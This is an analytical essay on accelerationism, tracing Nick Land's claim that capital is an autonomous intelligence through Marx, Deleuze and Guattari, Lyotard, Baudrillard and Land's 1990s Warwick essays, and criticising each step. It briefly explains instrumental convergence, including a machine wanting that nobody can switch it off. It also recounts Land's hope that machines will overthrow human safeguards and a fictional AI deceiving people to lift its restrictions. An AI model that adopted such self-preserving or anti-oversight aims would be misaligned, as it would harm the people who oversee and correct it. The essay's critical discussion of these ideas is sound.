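# Capital as an Autonomous Intelligence: Accelerationist Theories, Their Heirs and Their Critics

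## What it means to call capital an intelligence

Accelerationists want to intensify the changes capitalism causes, or think that nobody can stop them. The most radical version of this view comes from Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Capital usually means wealth used to produce more wealth, and the process by which this repeats. Land holds that this process directs itself, is already a kind of artificial intelligence, and uses human beings for a time without depending on their purposes.

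Land put the idea in its shortest form at a conference in March 2014. In *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, Land (2014) said that the question in the title had guided all his work for twenty years. "Teleological" comes from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal, so he means that capitalism and artificial intelligence share a destination. The claim requires the growth of markets and the growth of machine intelligence to be one movement toward the same end, but it does not require a stock exchange to resemble a chatbot.

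Land's evidence that day was mostly that people discuss AI and markets in similar ways. Researchers who study self-organising machines, such as the biologist Stuart Kauffman with his randomly wired circuits, talk about spontaneous order and emergence, and defenders of free markets have done the same for decades. Land also noticed that some people who once worked on building AI had turned to asking how to protect the public from it, and he thought political economy had its counterpart to them. He then asked the audience whether anyone could still usefully separate the two discussions. The resemblance is suggestive, but fields borrow each other's metaphors all the time, and a shared vocabulary is weak evidence that they are heading to the same place. The case has to rest on a mechanism, and Land relies on feedback.

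White supremacists who use terror to hasten social collapse, including the gunman who murdered 51 people in Christchurch in 2019, also call their strategy accelerationism. The philosopher Vincent Lê (2026) explains in *The No-Human Future* that the philosophy of the same name is older and quite different.

### Feedback

In a feedback loop, the result of a process affects the process itself. A thermostat is the standard example of negative feedback, in which a change triggers a response that reverses it. When the room cools below twenty degrees, a switch starts the boiler, and when the room has warmed, the switch stops it. After ten years of operation, the temperature will still be close to twenty degrees.

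Positive feedback is a loop in which a change causes more of the same change. When a microphone is too near its own loudspeaker, it picks up a faint hum, the amplifier strengthens the hum, and the loudspeaker plays it back into the microphone. If each trip round the loop doubles the hum's strength, the hum is 1,024 times as strong after ten trips, which take a fraction of a second. Engineers call this multiplier the loop gain. With the same wiring, the hum grows into a howl if the gain is above one and dies away if it is below one. The howl levels off when the amplifier reaches the limit of its power, so a loop can reinforce itself and still depend on a supply from outside.

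Land also uses the thermostat as an example in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), where it stands for everything that keeps a society in place. He contrasts it with capitalism, a circuit in which commerce and industry stimulate each other. A weaver who sells more cloth can buy a second loom, two looms make cheaper cloth, and more people buy cheaper cloth. The weavers in the next village, who can't match the price, leave their trade and go to town. Land calls this last effect deterritorialization, the loosening of people, things and customs from fixed places and roles. He took the term from the French writers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari.

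### Money that becomes more money

The economic half of this idea is much older than cybernetics. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Karl Marx compared two ways of using money. In one, a peasant sells corn for £3 and buys clothes with the money. Marx writes this as C–M–C, because a commodity becomes money, which becomes another commodity. The process ends when the peasant wears the clothes.

A merchant does the reverse, spending £100 on 2,000 pounds of cotton in order to resell it. He starts and ends with money, so the exchange has a point only if the amounts differ. Marx writes this circuit as M–C–M′, where M′ = M + ΔM. If the merchant sells the cotton for £110, M is £100 and the increment ΔM, which Marx calls surplus-value, is £10.

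The next step is the one accelerationists care about. A person needs only so much corn and clothing, but the merchant can begin the round again with £110 just as he did with £100. If he lays out everything he has each time and always gains a tenth, he holds £121 after the second round, £133.10 after the third, about £259 after the tenth and more than £11,700 after the fiftieth. Marx concludes that the circulation of capital has "no limits".

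Those figures assume that the cotton sells at a profit and that the merchant reinvests the proceeds. Marx notes that either condition can fail. The cotton may fetch only £50, which puts the loop gain below one, or the merchant may spend the £110 on himself, and the money stops being capital. Each round therefore depends on someone putting the money back in. Marx says a person functions as a capitalist only in so far as his sole motive is to gain ever more wealth, and he calls such a person capital personified. A merchant may retire and enjoy his money, but he then leaves that role, and others go on filling it.

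Marx also wrote that value, as it passes from money to goods and back, takes on "an automatically active character", in the wording of the first English translation. The German is *automatisches Subjekt*, which a later translator rendered as "automatic subject", the phrase now used in nearly every discussion of whether capital is an agent. Marx's readers dispute how seriously he meant it. A few lines later he describes value as laying golden eggs, which sounds more like metaphor than literal description.

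### Three terms from the theory of AI

An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which machines design ever more capable successors. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design even better machines.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. If it is true, a machine far cleverer than any person could devote itself to counting grains of sand, and its cleverness would give it no reason to stop.

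Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. A machine built to count grains of sand and one built to cure disease would both do better if they had more computers and nobody could switch them off.

An intelligence explosion has the same structure as Marx's circuit of capital, with capability in place of money, and Land thinks the two are one process. He rejects the orthogonality thesis because he thinks growth, survival and greater intelligence, which are useful means to almost any goal, are the only ends that last.

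### The five claims

To call capital an intelligence is to make several claims, some nearly commonplace and others extraordinary.

1. Accumulation feeds itself.
2. Markets process information no person has.
3. The process has a direction no participant chose or can change.
4. That direction is machine intelligence.
5. There are no good grounds to resist it.

Each claim is stronger than the one before. The first is that accumulation feeds itself, as in Marx's circuit of capital or compound interest. Few economists of any school would deny that this happens, though they disagree about how long it can continue. It requires no intelligence, since money left in a savings account also grows this way.

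The claim that markets process information attributes to them something a little like thought. When frost kills part of a coffee crop, the price rises, and people on the other side of the world drink less coffee without having heard about the frost. Buyers and sellers have together responded to a fact that hardly any of them knew. But a system can process information without having an aim, as a pocket calculator does.

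The third claim is that the process has an aim, or something that works like one. Land uses the word "teleonomy" here, which Oscar Tyler explains in *The Future Takes Care of Itself* as referring to systems that behave as if they had goals, without needing conscious intention. Evolution by natural selection is the familiar example. So the claim does not require capital to have feelings or plans. It does require that nobody chose the process and that nobody can change it, and the second part is much harder to establish. Nobody chose the smog of Victorian London, but Parliament eventually legislated against it. Land needs the process to be both unchosen and beyond human control, which is what he means when he writes that mankind is capital's "temporary host, not its master". Tyler thinks that at about this point Land inflates a historical tendency into a principle and starts treating capital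 as an agent when it had only looked autonomous. That is probably the most common objection to Land, and it does not affect the claims about accumulation and information.

A self-feeding economy could have a direction of its own without heading toward machine intelligence. It could end in a few monopolies or run out of fuel, much as feedback in a loudspeaker stops growing at the amplifier's limit. The claim that it is heading toward machine intelligence needs a reason why competition would reward cheaper and better thinking above everything else, and keep rewarding it once the thinking is no longer human. Land sees that reason in the circuit itself, which he says becomes more automatic the more tightly it closes.

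The last claim differs from the others because it concerns what people ought to do, and no fact about where a process is heading settles that. Doctors, for example, treat patients they know they cannot cure. Land gives two arguments for the claim in the 2017 essay. The first is that deliberation takes time and the process is using that time up, so any decision to act will come too late. At most this shows that resistance would fail, not that nobody has grounds to resist. The second, more fundamental argument is that the process is itself the critique of everything that stands in its way, and so is not something for people to criticise from outside. Rejecting this argument requires a standard of judgement that capital has not already dissolved, and much of the dispute between Land and his opponents is about whether one exists.

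A person can accept the first two claims without accepting the others. A central banker who raises interest rates to cool a boom believes that accumulation feeds itself, since otherwise there would be no boom to cool. She also relies on markets to process information, because her rate works only through the decisions of many borrowers who know their own affairs better than she does. But she acts as if people can change where the process goes, and her rate rise corrects it much as a thermostat corrects temperature. Land would reply that such corrections are only "retardations", his word for whatever slows the circuit down without changing what it is. They disagree, then, about whether the corrections are as much a part of the system as the runaway growth, which is partly a question of fact.

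Others accept only some of the claims. Many people who work on AI safety find the first four uncomfortably plausible and see them as the best reason to resist. The Silicon Valley investor Marc Andreessen, whom Lê quotes, agrees with Land that nobody should hold the machine back, but his reason is that it "works for us", which Land's theory denies.

### The schools in order

This line of thought begins in 1972, when Deleuze, a philosopher, and Guattari, a psychoanalyst, published *Anti-Oedipus*. Jean-François Lyotard and other French philosophers published related books later that decade. In 1995 Land and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (Ccru) at Warwick. It had broken up by the early 2000s. Land did not call his philosophy accelerationism in those years. The name came from a critic, Benjamin Noys, in 2010.

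Between 2012 and 2014 this family of theories split. Land's essays on the "Dark Enlightenment" (2012) tied him to neoreaction, the anti-democratic and anti-egalitarian online movement started by the programmer Curtis Yarvin. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams launched left accelerationism with a manifesto in 2013, and the rationalist inhumanism of Reza Negarestani, Ray Brassier and Peter Wolfendale developed alongside it. In 2014 the blogger Scott Alexander published an essay on Moloch, his name for the force that makes competitors give up what all of them value.

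Two pseudonymous Twitter users coined "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in 2022, and Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* brought much the same outlook to a wider public in 2023. In 2025 AI safety researchers gave the name "gradual disempowerment" to the prospect of institutions that run on AI and stop depending on people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) is among the works that describe accelerationism as a current influence on how companies develop AI. The journalist Matthew d'Ancona warned readers not to ignore Land in *Nick Land the dark magus of AI*, and VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* describes a San Francisco party where Land was guest of honour and Yarvin and the musician Grimes were present.

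## French philosophy of the 1970s: going further into the market

In May 1968 a student revolt and a strike of several million workers brought France to a standstill. The unions settled for higher wages, and in June the governing party won an election by a landslide. Mackay and Avanessian's 2014 anthology *#ACCELERATE#* traces the first open statements of accelerationism to French writers who then gave up on party politics and looked for a way out through the forces capitalism itself sets loose.

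Deleuze and Guattari's *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) starts from the question of why people fight for their servitude as stubbornly as if it were their salvation. Spinoza had asked this in the seventeenth century, and the psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich asked it again about fascism. Reich thought the masses had wanted fascism, rather than being tricked into it, and that a theory of politics had to explain why. *Anti-Oedipus* attempts such a theory, which is why a book about capitalism opens with a long account of desire.

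### Desire as production

Philosophers since Plato have mostly treated desire as a lack, meaning that people want what they don't have. Psychoanalysts kept this view and added that the mind makes up for the missing object with fantasies. They traced these fantasies to the Oedipus complex, the child's longing for one parent and rivalry with the other.

Deleuze and Guattari hold that desire makes things: "If desire produces, its product is real." Their model is a chain of bodily "machines", meaning anything that cuts into a flow and passes something on. A cow gives milk, a mouth interrupts the milk, and a stomach interrupts what the mouth lets through. The chain needs no owner, and the self who says "I want" comes later. They describe factories in the same way, treating desire and manufacturing as one system of production on two scales.

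On this view, lack comes after desire and is created by society. Deleuze and Guattari argue that in a market economy a dominant class deliberately organises want amid plenty. This is easier to believe of the latest car than of bread. They anticipate the objection that people, unlike green plants, have to eat, but dismiss it by remarking that the poor desire few things, chiefly the ones that others keep taking from them. This may explain who causes hunger, but it hardly shows that hunger isn't a lack.

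### What happens to a yam

In their account, the main task of every society before capitalism was to *code* its flows of goods, people and seed. A code is a rule that fixes what a thing is, who may have it and what may be given for it. One of their examples comes from the anthropologist Paul Bohannan, who studied the Tiv, a farming people in what is now Nigeria. The Tiv sorted what they exchanged into three circuits: everyday goods, prestige goods such as cattle and brass rods, and rights over women and children. The owner of a yam, an everyday good, could swap it for a chicken or a cooking pot, but the Tiv had no common unit for valuing yams, brass rods and marriages. The rules came from kinship and the land, outside anything a modern reader would call the economy, and they limited gain, since having more yams did not give a man more prestige goods or rights over women.

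The Tiv had no king. If a conqueror had arrived, he would have *overcoded* the yam. Villagers would have kept growing and sharing it by the old rules, but part of each harvest would have been his, because the soil and the rain would have counted as his gift. Deleuze and Guattari call this despotic machine the first great deterritorialization, because it takes the harvest out of the villagers' own arrangements and ties it to a distant ruler.

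British officials brought the Tiv coins and a tax payable in them, and soon yams, brass rods and bridewealth all had prices. In Deleuze and Guattari's terms, money *decoded* the yam. They grant that decoding can mean understanding and translating a code, but it also means destroying the code, or keeping it only as folklore. A trader could now buy yams to sell in town and, like Marx's cotton merchant, go on buying and selling indefinitely. He had no interest in what a yam meant to its grower. Bohannan heard Tiv elders curse money as they watched lorries carry the food away.

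Even so, money and trade are not enough to produce capitalism. Rome had private property, great fortunes and dispossessed farmers, but it developed a slave economy. Capitalism also required people with nothing to sell but their labour to meet owners of money who could buy it and put it to work. The yam grower has to lose his land, hire himself out to a plantation and buy his yams with the wages. Deleuze and Guattari insist that these two groups might never have met, and that the only universal history is a history of contingency.

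Once the loosened flows have met, capitalism binds them again with what Deleuze and Guattari call an *axiomatic*, rather than with a new code. In mathematics, axioms relate terms without defining them, and wages, prices and interest rates likewise relate yams and shampoo without regard to what they are. Axioms are also easy to add. If the plantation workers strike, the state can set a minimum wage, and if the price of yams collapses, it can guarantee a price. Deleuze and Guattari give the New Deal and the recognition of trade unions as examples. They grant that such gains are real but think they leave the system as it was.

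The last step is reterritorialization. The labourer takes his yam home and eats it with his wife and child in a private kitchen. His family once organised the planting but now mostly consumes. The government protects the plantation's title deeds and may promote the yam as a national dish. Deleuze and Guattari describe such revivals of nation, tradition and family as archaisms with a current function. They also place the Oedipus complex in the private household. A child who meets the world only through two parents learns that all desire is about them, and the psychoanalyst then reinforces this belief.

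Loosening and binding happen together, as runaway and regulating feedback within a single system. The state, with its central bank and its police, is the main regulator. Land left out the regulating half when he took over the theory, a change his critics have emphasized.

### "Accelerate the process"

The lines that accelerationists quote come at the end of a discussion of banking. Deleuze and Guattari ask which path is the revolutionary one, and whether there is one. They first consider withdrawing from the world market, as Samir Amin advised Third World countries to do, and call this a curious revival of the fascist "economic solution", meaning national self-sufficiency. They then ask whether the path might be to go further into the movement of the market, of decoding and deterritorialization. Perhaps, they say, the flows are not yet decoded enough, and one should not withdraw from the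 process but "accelerate the process", as Nietzsche put it, because "we haven't seen anything yet".

Amin was an Egyptian economist who held that trade with rich countries kept poor ones poor. Samara (2020), in *A Brief Reading on Samir Amin's Delinking*, reports that he considered "de-linking" imperative for any country on the periphery of the world economy. He was an odd target because, as Kussumi and Azevedo point out in *Axioms of Capitalist Accumulation*, Deleuze and Guattari took much of their own picture of centre and periphery from him, and eight pages before the famous passage they cite him on how deterritorialization spreads from rich countries to poor ones. They accept his account of the problem but reject de-linking as the solution. The fascist label is also unfair, since by de-linking Amin meant that a country should choose its trade by its own needs, not that it should close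 its borders. Later in the book, Deleuze and Guattari make the better argument that a socialist state that takes over production still has to extract a surplus, invest it and keep accounts in money, so a country that retreats behind its own state does not escape the problem. This is an objection to Amin's proposal, but it gives no peasant country a reason to open its markets.

In a notebook of 1887, Nietzsche wrote that nobody should obstruct the levelling of Europeans into a uniform mass, and that one should even hasten it. He hoped that this mass would provide the occasion for a stronger type of human being who stood apart from it. Deleuze and Guattari took from him the idea that the way out of a process may be to carry it through to its end, but they did not share his hope for a new aristocracy.

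In his 2017 essay, Land names Marx as an earlier forerunner. Marx told an audience in Brussels in January 1848 that free trade meant the freedom of capital to crush the worker, but he voted for it anyway. He argued that tariffs preserved the old order, while free trade broke up nations and drove workers and owners to open conflict, and so "the free trade system hastens the social revolution". Marx expected an organised working class to take over at the end of this process. Deleuze and Guattari are much vaguer about who would take over, and Land doesn't want anyone to.

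Readers dispute whether Deleuze and Guattari were recommending anything. Those who think they were can also point to a later passage, where the two write that "one can never go far enough in the direction of deterritorialization", a thought they repeat at the very end of the book. A contributor to *Anti-Oedipus* (1977), an issue of the American journal *Semiotext(e)* devoted to the book, saw this as a gamble on finding revolution at the strong points of capitalism, "no longer moving against the grain". By 1976 the philosopher Gilles Lipovetsky had already asserted what Deleuze and Guattari had put as questions. In a passage that Mackay and Avanessian single out as the most explicit of the period, he defined revolutionary actions as those that complete capital's own rhythm, since capital had never ceased to be revolutionary.

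However, the passage is a string of questions followed by a "perhaps", which weakens the market reading. Deleuze and Guattari also say that they have no political programme, and that one drawn from their method would be "grotesque and disquieting". The biggest difficulty for the market reading is their warning that it is a "serious error" to identify capitalist flows with schizophrenic ones. By schizophrenia they mean flows with neither code nor axiomatic, a condition capitalism approaches but always holds off. They do not mean the illness, and they joke that they have never seen a schizophrenic, though Guattari had worked at a psychiatric clinic since the 1950s.

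The process that Deleuze and Guattari want to accelerate could be decoding or the market, since their sentence mentions both. If it is decoding, a bigger plantation with more lorries may not help, because each advance brings new axioms that bind what it loosens. If it is the market, expanding the plantation is itself revolutionary. *The genealogy of Nick Land's anti-anthropocentric philosophy* (Overy, 2015) contrasts the "left" and "right" readings of Deleuze that have developed since. *Anti-Oedipus* as a whole favours the left reading, because Deleuze and Guattari value the market for what it dissolves and call the profit system insane from one end to the other. But they never explain how anyone could speed up the dissolving without the binding, which leaves room for the right-wing reading.

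### Lyotard and Baudrillard

Jean-François Lyotard had spent a decade in a small revolutionary Marxist group. Deleuze and Guattari praised his earlier work but complained that he had let lack back into desire. In *Libidinal Economy* (1974) he went much further than they did. Marxists usually held that English peasants went into mines and mills to avoid starving. Lyotard replied that they "enjoyed the mad destruction of their organic body", along with the loss of their villages and peasant identities. The French word for this enjoyment, *jouissance*, covers sexual climax and can include pain, so it doesn't imply that they liked the job. Lyotard thought "work or die" was a poor explanation because people who accept a slow death in a foundry have put some desire into it.

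He offers no testimony from miners, and the historical record is full of machine-breaking, strikes and campaigns for a shorter working day. A defender can reply that workers may strike against what they unconsciously enjoy. That may be true, but then no evidence could count against the claim. The claim is more useful as an attack on intellectuals who are sure they know what workers really want.

The sociologist Jean Baudrillard thought the language of production and desire was out of date. In *Symbolic Exchange and Death* (1976) he argued that money, labour and goods had become signs that refer only to one another, as currencies do once they are no longer tied to gold. He saw strikes and wage claims as part of this system. His alternative came from Marcel Mauss's study of gifts, in which whoever gives what others cannot repay gains power over them. Employers hold this power over workers,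 who can never give back anything equal to the work they are given. The only challenge the system could not absorb, he thought, would be a gift it could not return. His main example was death, as when hostage-takers stake their own lives. Apart from this, he advised pushing things to the limit, where they would collapse on their own.

Baudrillard, Lyotard, and Deleuze and Guattari disagreed about societies such as the Tiv. Baudrillard thought gift societies had something that capitalism had destroyed and that could still return to haunt it. Lyotard denied that there was anything to miss, because he thought buying and selling carried as much intensity as any ritual exchange. Deleuze and Guattari had no nostalgia for the old codes, which societies cut into people's bodies, but they distinguished desire that escapes power from desire that clings to it. Lyotard gave up that distinction, and so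 had no ground for preferring revolt to work in a foundry. Baudrillard made the sharpest objection to the other two positions in *Forget Foucault* (1977), where he argued that desire as they described it, always flowing and circulating faster, was an exact copy of capital.

### Second thoughts

Deleuze and Guattari returned to the subject in *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980) with much more cautious advice. They now said that remaining organised and subjected is not the worst that can happen. It is worse to tear everything down so fast that it collapses and comes back heavier than before, and they had in mind both addicts and fascist states bent on their own destruction. They advised keeping a little of the old order each day and working with "a very fine file" instead of a sledgehammer. *Anti-Oedipus* had already quoted Van Gogh on filing through a wall slowly and patiently, though admirers of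 "accelerate the process" tend to skip that line. But their view of reform had changed, and they now thought it a mistake to stand aloof from struggles over axioms, such as those for jobs or the vote.

Lyotard later rejected *Libidinal Economy*. By 1979 he was saying that a politics cannot be based on a search for intensities, because such a search leaves out the problem of injustice. In the 1980s he called the work his "evil book".

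These writers all accepted that accumulation feeds itself. None argued that markets process information no person has, and Deleuze and Guattari called money and the market capitalism's "true police". Deleuze and Guattari partly accepted that accumulation has a direction nobody can change. In their account the capitalist is "the first servant of the ravenous machine", but the machine arose by accident and can still break. Their contemporary Jacques Camatte went further and concluded that capital had become independent of human will. According to Mackay and Avanessian, he still urged people to leave its world. Only Lyotard, in 1974, was tempted by the claim that there are no good grounds to resist, and he later changed his mind because of injustice.

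Nobody in the group held that capitalism is heading toward machine intelligence, and *Anti-Oedipus* argues against the idea. Deleuze and Guattari write that capitalism creates machines, not the other way round. In their account, a firm adopts an invention only when it promises a profit, which is usually later than the science would allow, and keeps its old equipment until then. They add that the axiomatic is not an automatic or cybernetic machine, because it depends on offices, officials and decisions.

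## Warwick in the 1990s: capital as an intelligence arriving from the future

Twenty years after *Anti-Oedipus*, Nick Land called its remark that the capitalist axiomatic is not a cybernetic machine "almost Hegelian in its preposterous humanism". Deleuze and Guattari were thinking of the officials who add rules such as a minimum wage or a guaranteed price. Land regarded those officials as components of the machine. On his view, a minister who answers a strike with a wage law is doing what a thermostat does when the room cools, even if he deliberates first. Counting the officials as part of the machine allowed Land to claim that capitalism is on its way to becoming a machine intelligence, which nobody in Paris had said.

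The remark comes from "Circuitries" (1992), now in Land's *Fanged Noumena* (2011), which collects two decades of his essays. Land came to the idea partly through Immanuel Kant. Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier, the book's editors, explain that he saw the same problem in Kant and in capitalism. Kant asked where new knowledge comes from, and a capitalist economy has to find new sources of growth. The mind and the economy both depend on something outside themselves and admit it only on their own terms. The mind, as Kant describes it, sorts every sensation into forms it already has, and rich countries buy the labour of the poor while keeping the poor at a distance. Land's example in the late 1980s was apartheid. He hoped then that unrestrained trade would dissolve nations, races and the patriarchal family, and he expected militant feminists to lead the way.

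Sadie Plant had written her doctorate on the Situationists, French radicals who thought consumer society could turn any protest into something else to sell. Lê (2022), in *The Most Radical Philosopher*, reads her early work as a search for criticism that nobody in power could absorb. He argues that she turned to technology when she saw increasingly autonomous machines opening a space outside consumer society.

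According to the music critic Simon Reynolds (2009) in *Renegade Academia*, Warwick planned the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit around Plant when she arrived in 1995 with students from Birmingham. She left in March 1997, before the paperwork was complete, and Land ran the unit for its last year on campus. A professor told Reynolds that, officially, the unit had never existed. Land and Plant wrote the four texts discussed here before the unit began, so the group formed around ideas already in print or circulation.

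The Warwick writers borrowed a plot from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), and Land cast capital as its artificial intelligence, Wintermute. In the novel, Wintermute uses money and deceit to recruit criminals to remove the restrictions on its own mind, while a force called the Turing police tries to stop it. Most of the people who help Wintermute have little idea what it is trying to do.

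### "Circuitries": two kinds of runaway

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics in the 1940s, defined it as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It grew out of his wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns, and its typical device uses its last error to correct itself. Engineers in this tradition treated positive feedback as a fault. Land quotes the philosopher Kenneth Sayre, who wrote in 1976 that positive feedback, if unchecked, leads "to the destruction of the system itself".

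Land replies that Sayre has confused two kinds of runaway. Rabbits on a small island breed until they have eaten the grass, and then they starve. Land calls this a short-range runaway. In a long-range runaway, the loop rebuilds itself as it runs, so what comes out at the end is no longer the thing that started growing. He gives no industrial example, but the steam engine fits. The first engines pumped water out of British coal mines. Cheaper coal meant cheaper iron, cheaper iron meant more engines, and engines eventually pulled the trains that carried the coal. The engines had increased their own fuel supply, and those of 1850 had little in common with those of 1720.

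This partly answers the objection that a loudspeaker's howl stops at the limit of the amplifier, since some loops can raise the limit. But Land doesn't explain how to tell in advance which loops can do this, and the rabbits also multiply quickly for the first few years, before they reach their limit. His examples are Nietzsche's will to power, Freud's death drive and the chemist Ilya Prigogine's work on structures that keep their order by using up energy, as a whirlpool does. Only Prigogine's work is a scientific finding, although a whirlpool does not redesign itself.

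In "Circuitries", Land also allowed that artificial intelligence might take "a few decades" to surpass the biological kind, but he thought it superstitious to expect human dominance to last for centuries. Machines now outdo most people at much intellectual work, so his forecast was a good one.

Most of the fiction is in the opening poem, about a television signal breaking up, and the closing question, about how it would feel to be a guerrilla smuggled back from the future. Some of it also enters the argument. Like Deleuze and Guattari, Land separates schizophrenia as a process of coming loose from schizophrenia the illness, but he then calls psychiatric patients prisoners of war from the future. That claim depends on confusing the process with the illness, and he offers no evidence for it.

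### "Machinic Desire": the human security system

"Machinic Desire" (1993) opens with a scene from the film *Blade Runner* in which a replicant, an artificial human, shoots the examiner who is testing whether he is one. Land sides with the replicant and predicts that replicants will overthrow what he calls the human security system.

Land uses the name "Human Security System" for everything that keeps the outside out, from the state and the family down to the individual self. He says it has one law, "the outside must pass by way of the inside". He takes the model from Freud, who pictured a simple organism as a bubble whose outer layer filters what reaches it. A visa filters foreign workers in a similar way, as marriage does strangers joining a family. Land counts Wiener as part of the system too, because Wiener wanted to keep feedback under control.

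The comparison does pick out something that passports, marriages and selves have in common. But "system" also suggests one organisation with one purpose, and trade unions and border forces often work against each other. A villager who objects to a factory because it poisons the river is opposing that factory, not defending humanity. The term treats every reason to resist as a defensive reflex, which leaves no room for a good reason. Land also changes the theory he inherited from Deleuze and Guattari, who thought that capitalism itself does the binding as well as the loosening. He attributes the binding to an enemy of capital, although his capital still needs title deeds, courts and a currency that people trust.

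In another 1993 essay, "Making It with Death", Land attacked Deleuze and Guattari for warning against loosening everything too fast. He summarized their warning as a claim that people who don't obey their fathers will become Nazis. He argued that anyone who believes unrestrained desire ends in genocide will welcome any restraint, from liberal humanism to the remains of Jewish and Christian morality. This is a fair worry about how politicians use the memory of Nazism, but it does not show that the warning is false.

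The best argument in "Machinic Desire" draws on a puzzle about the origin of life. Natural selection needs molecules that copy themselves, but such molecules seem too complicated to have appeared without selection. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith suggested that clay crystals copied themselves first, and that DNA began as part of these crystals and eventually copied itself without them. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought the same thing was about to happen again, with machines taking over from DNA. Land uses both ideas to show how one kind of copier can develop inside another and replace it without anyone intending it. The clay hypothesis has never had much experimental support, but Land's argument doesn't depend on it. The comparison shows that capital could develop through people and then replace them, but not that it is doing so. In "CyberGothic", a companion essay, Land concedes that machines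 still cannot reproduce without human society.

Land also asks what a person with ten billion dollars wants when he tries to double it. No appetite explains this, so Land drops the word "greed" and compares the billionaire to an automatic control device, much as Marx had described the capitalist as capital personified. He concludes that revolutionaries should press for "ever more uninhibited marketization". He supports this by splicing together two passages of *Anti-Oedipus* in a way that omits the original "perhaps". He calls markets the "immanent intelligence" of the economy but doesn't explain how a market would think.

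### "Cyberpositive": demand that grows by being met

Plant and Land first presented "Cyberpositive" in 1992 at a symposium on drug culture, according to the online archive Aphelis, and published it in 1994. They coined the title from "cybernetic" and "positive feedback". Wiener had valued the feedback that keeps systems stable, but they valued runaway feedback, which they thought drove history. They also introduced the term "anastrophe" for the future coming together, as the counterpart of catastrophe, the past coming apart. When a mill closes and its work moves to another continent, people in the town see a catastrophe, while someone looking at the world economy may see a new network assembling itself.

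The essay, which Mackay and Avanessian reprint, treats addiction as the pattern for consumer demand. Marx's peasant buys clothes, wears them and is content, whereas with Coca-Cola, which once contained cocaine, "the more you do the more you want". Plant and Land treat the drink and the drug trade as branches of one business, which sells things that create the need for more of themselves. This explains why demand need not run out, though it applies better to cigarettes and video games than to goods like cement.

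Plant and Land also claim that security defeats itself, because every improvement opens new ways in faster than it closes old ones. This is only a tendency in some contests between attackers and defenders. Antibiotics do breed resistant bacteria, and Colombian police broke up the Cali cartel in the mid-1990s without stopping the cocaine trade. But vaccination had wiped out smallpox by 1980, and the disease has not returned. Plant and Land's claim that vaccination programmes helped to spread immune deficiency is false.

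Sadie Plant and Nick Land's "Cyberpositive" calls capitalism "a viral contagion" and denies that people invented it. The comparison suits money that people keep reinvesting, since a virus has no plan and copies itself by using its host. The biological likeness goes no further, because nobody has identified anything in capital that works like genes. The essay moves between pharmacology, William Burroughs's novels and *Terminator 2* without marking the shifts, and readers who don't already know which statements are science will have trouble telling.

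### "Meltdown": a date for the end

Land read "Meltdown" at Warwick in May 1994. It begins, "The story goes like this: Earth is captured by a technocapital singularity". He uses "technocapital" to mean markets and technology as one process in which each speeds up the other. A singularity is a point at which growth becomes infinite. He starts with Renaissance calculation and ocean trade, and says that world commerce then destroyed every power that tried to put it all under one rule, including Napoleon's empire, the Third Reich and the Soviet bloc. Trade may have worn down the Soviet Union, but armies destroyed Napoleon's empire and the Third Reich, and the governments that fought Hitler rationed steel and fixed prices to do it.

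Land lists the thresholds along the way as 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The gaps between them are 256 years, 128, 64 and so on, each half the one before. The date *n* steps after 1500 is therefore

2012 − 512/2ⁿ

and because the halving never ends, infinitely many thresholds fall before 2012 and none after it. If some quantity doubles at each threshold, then in year *t* it is 512/(2012 − *t*) times its size in 1500, and in 2012 it is infinite. Compound interest never does this. It grows without limit, but it has a finite value on every date. Land calls his curve logistic, which is odd, since a logistic curve flattens out. He doesn't say what doubles, or what happened in 1756. Once he had picked the end point and the first gap, arithmetic supplied the rest, so the dates are no evidence that history is speeding up.

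Land makes a much better argument in only a few lines. Companies count human work as a wage cost and buy machines to reduce it. Competition therefore rewards whatever does a person's job more cheaply, and this isn't limited to manual jobs. Land writes that man is "a problem, drag" for capital. This is a real reason to expect the economy to move toward machine intelligence, and it doesn't rely on a film or a message from the future. It does depend on wages being high enough to make the machine worth buying, a qualification Deleuze and Guattari had attached to every invention.

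### An invasion from the future

In "Machinic Desire", Land writes that what people see as the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial ..." that assembles itself entirely from its enemy's resources. This claim could mean at least three things, and some are much better supported than others.

Taken literally, the claim that capital is an intelligence arriving from the future means that a future machine intelligence causes events now. Land's wording often suggests this reading, as when he writes in "Meltdown" of "the influence of the future upon its past". In *Terminator 2*, engineers build the hostile computer Skynet from the remains of a machine that Skynet sent back in time. Such a loop is consistent, but that is not enough reason to believe in one. We would also need a past event that earlier causes cannot explain, and Land names none. The building of cotton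 mills, for example, can be explained by the builders' own motives. Backward causation also raises an old puzzle. If an intelligence in 2060 caused the computer boom of the 1990s, people who have already seen the boom could still decide never to build the intelligence. Then either something always stops them, or the intelligence was never the cause. Land seems to reject the literal reading in "CyberGothic", where he denies that the virtual future is "a potential present further up the road of linear time".

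"Virtual" is Deleuze's term for what is real without being actual, and it suggests a milder reading, in which the future intelligence is an attractor, a state toward which a process tends. Rain that falls anywhere in a valley ends up in the lake at the bottom because of the valley's present shape, not because the lake pulls it. This reading fits Land's remark that people are being "drawn out" to artificial intelligence, and his claims about direction require it. Testing it would mean starting the process from several places to see whether it always ends in the same state, but there has been only one world economy. The Soviet Union, which had abolished most markets, also built computers, so the tendency might come from rivalry between states as much as from capital. But from the late 1960s Soviet engineers largely copied IBM's machines, so this was hardly a separate trial. People might also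 be able to block the process, as they can dam a valley.

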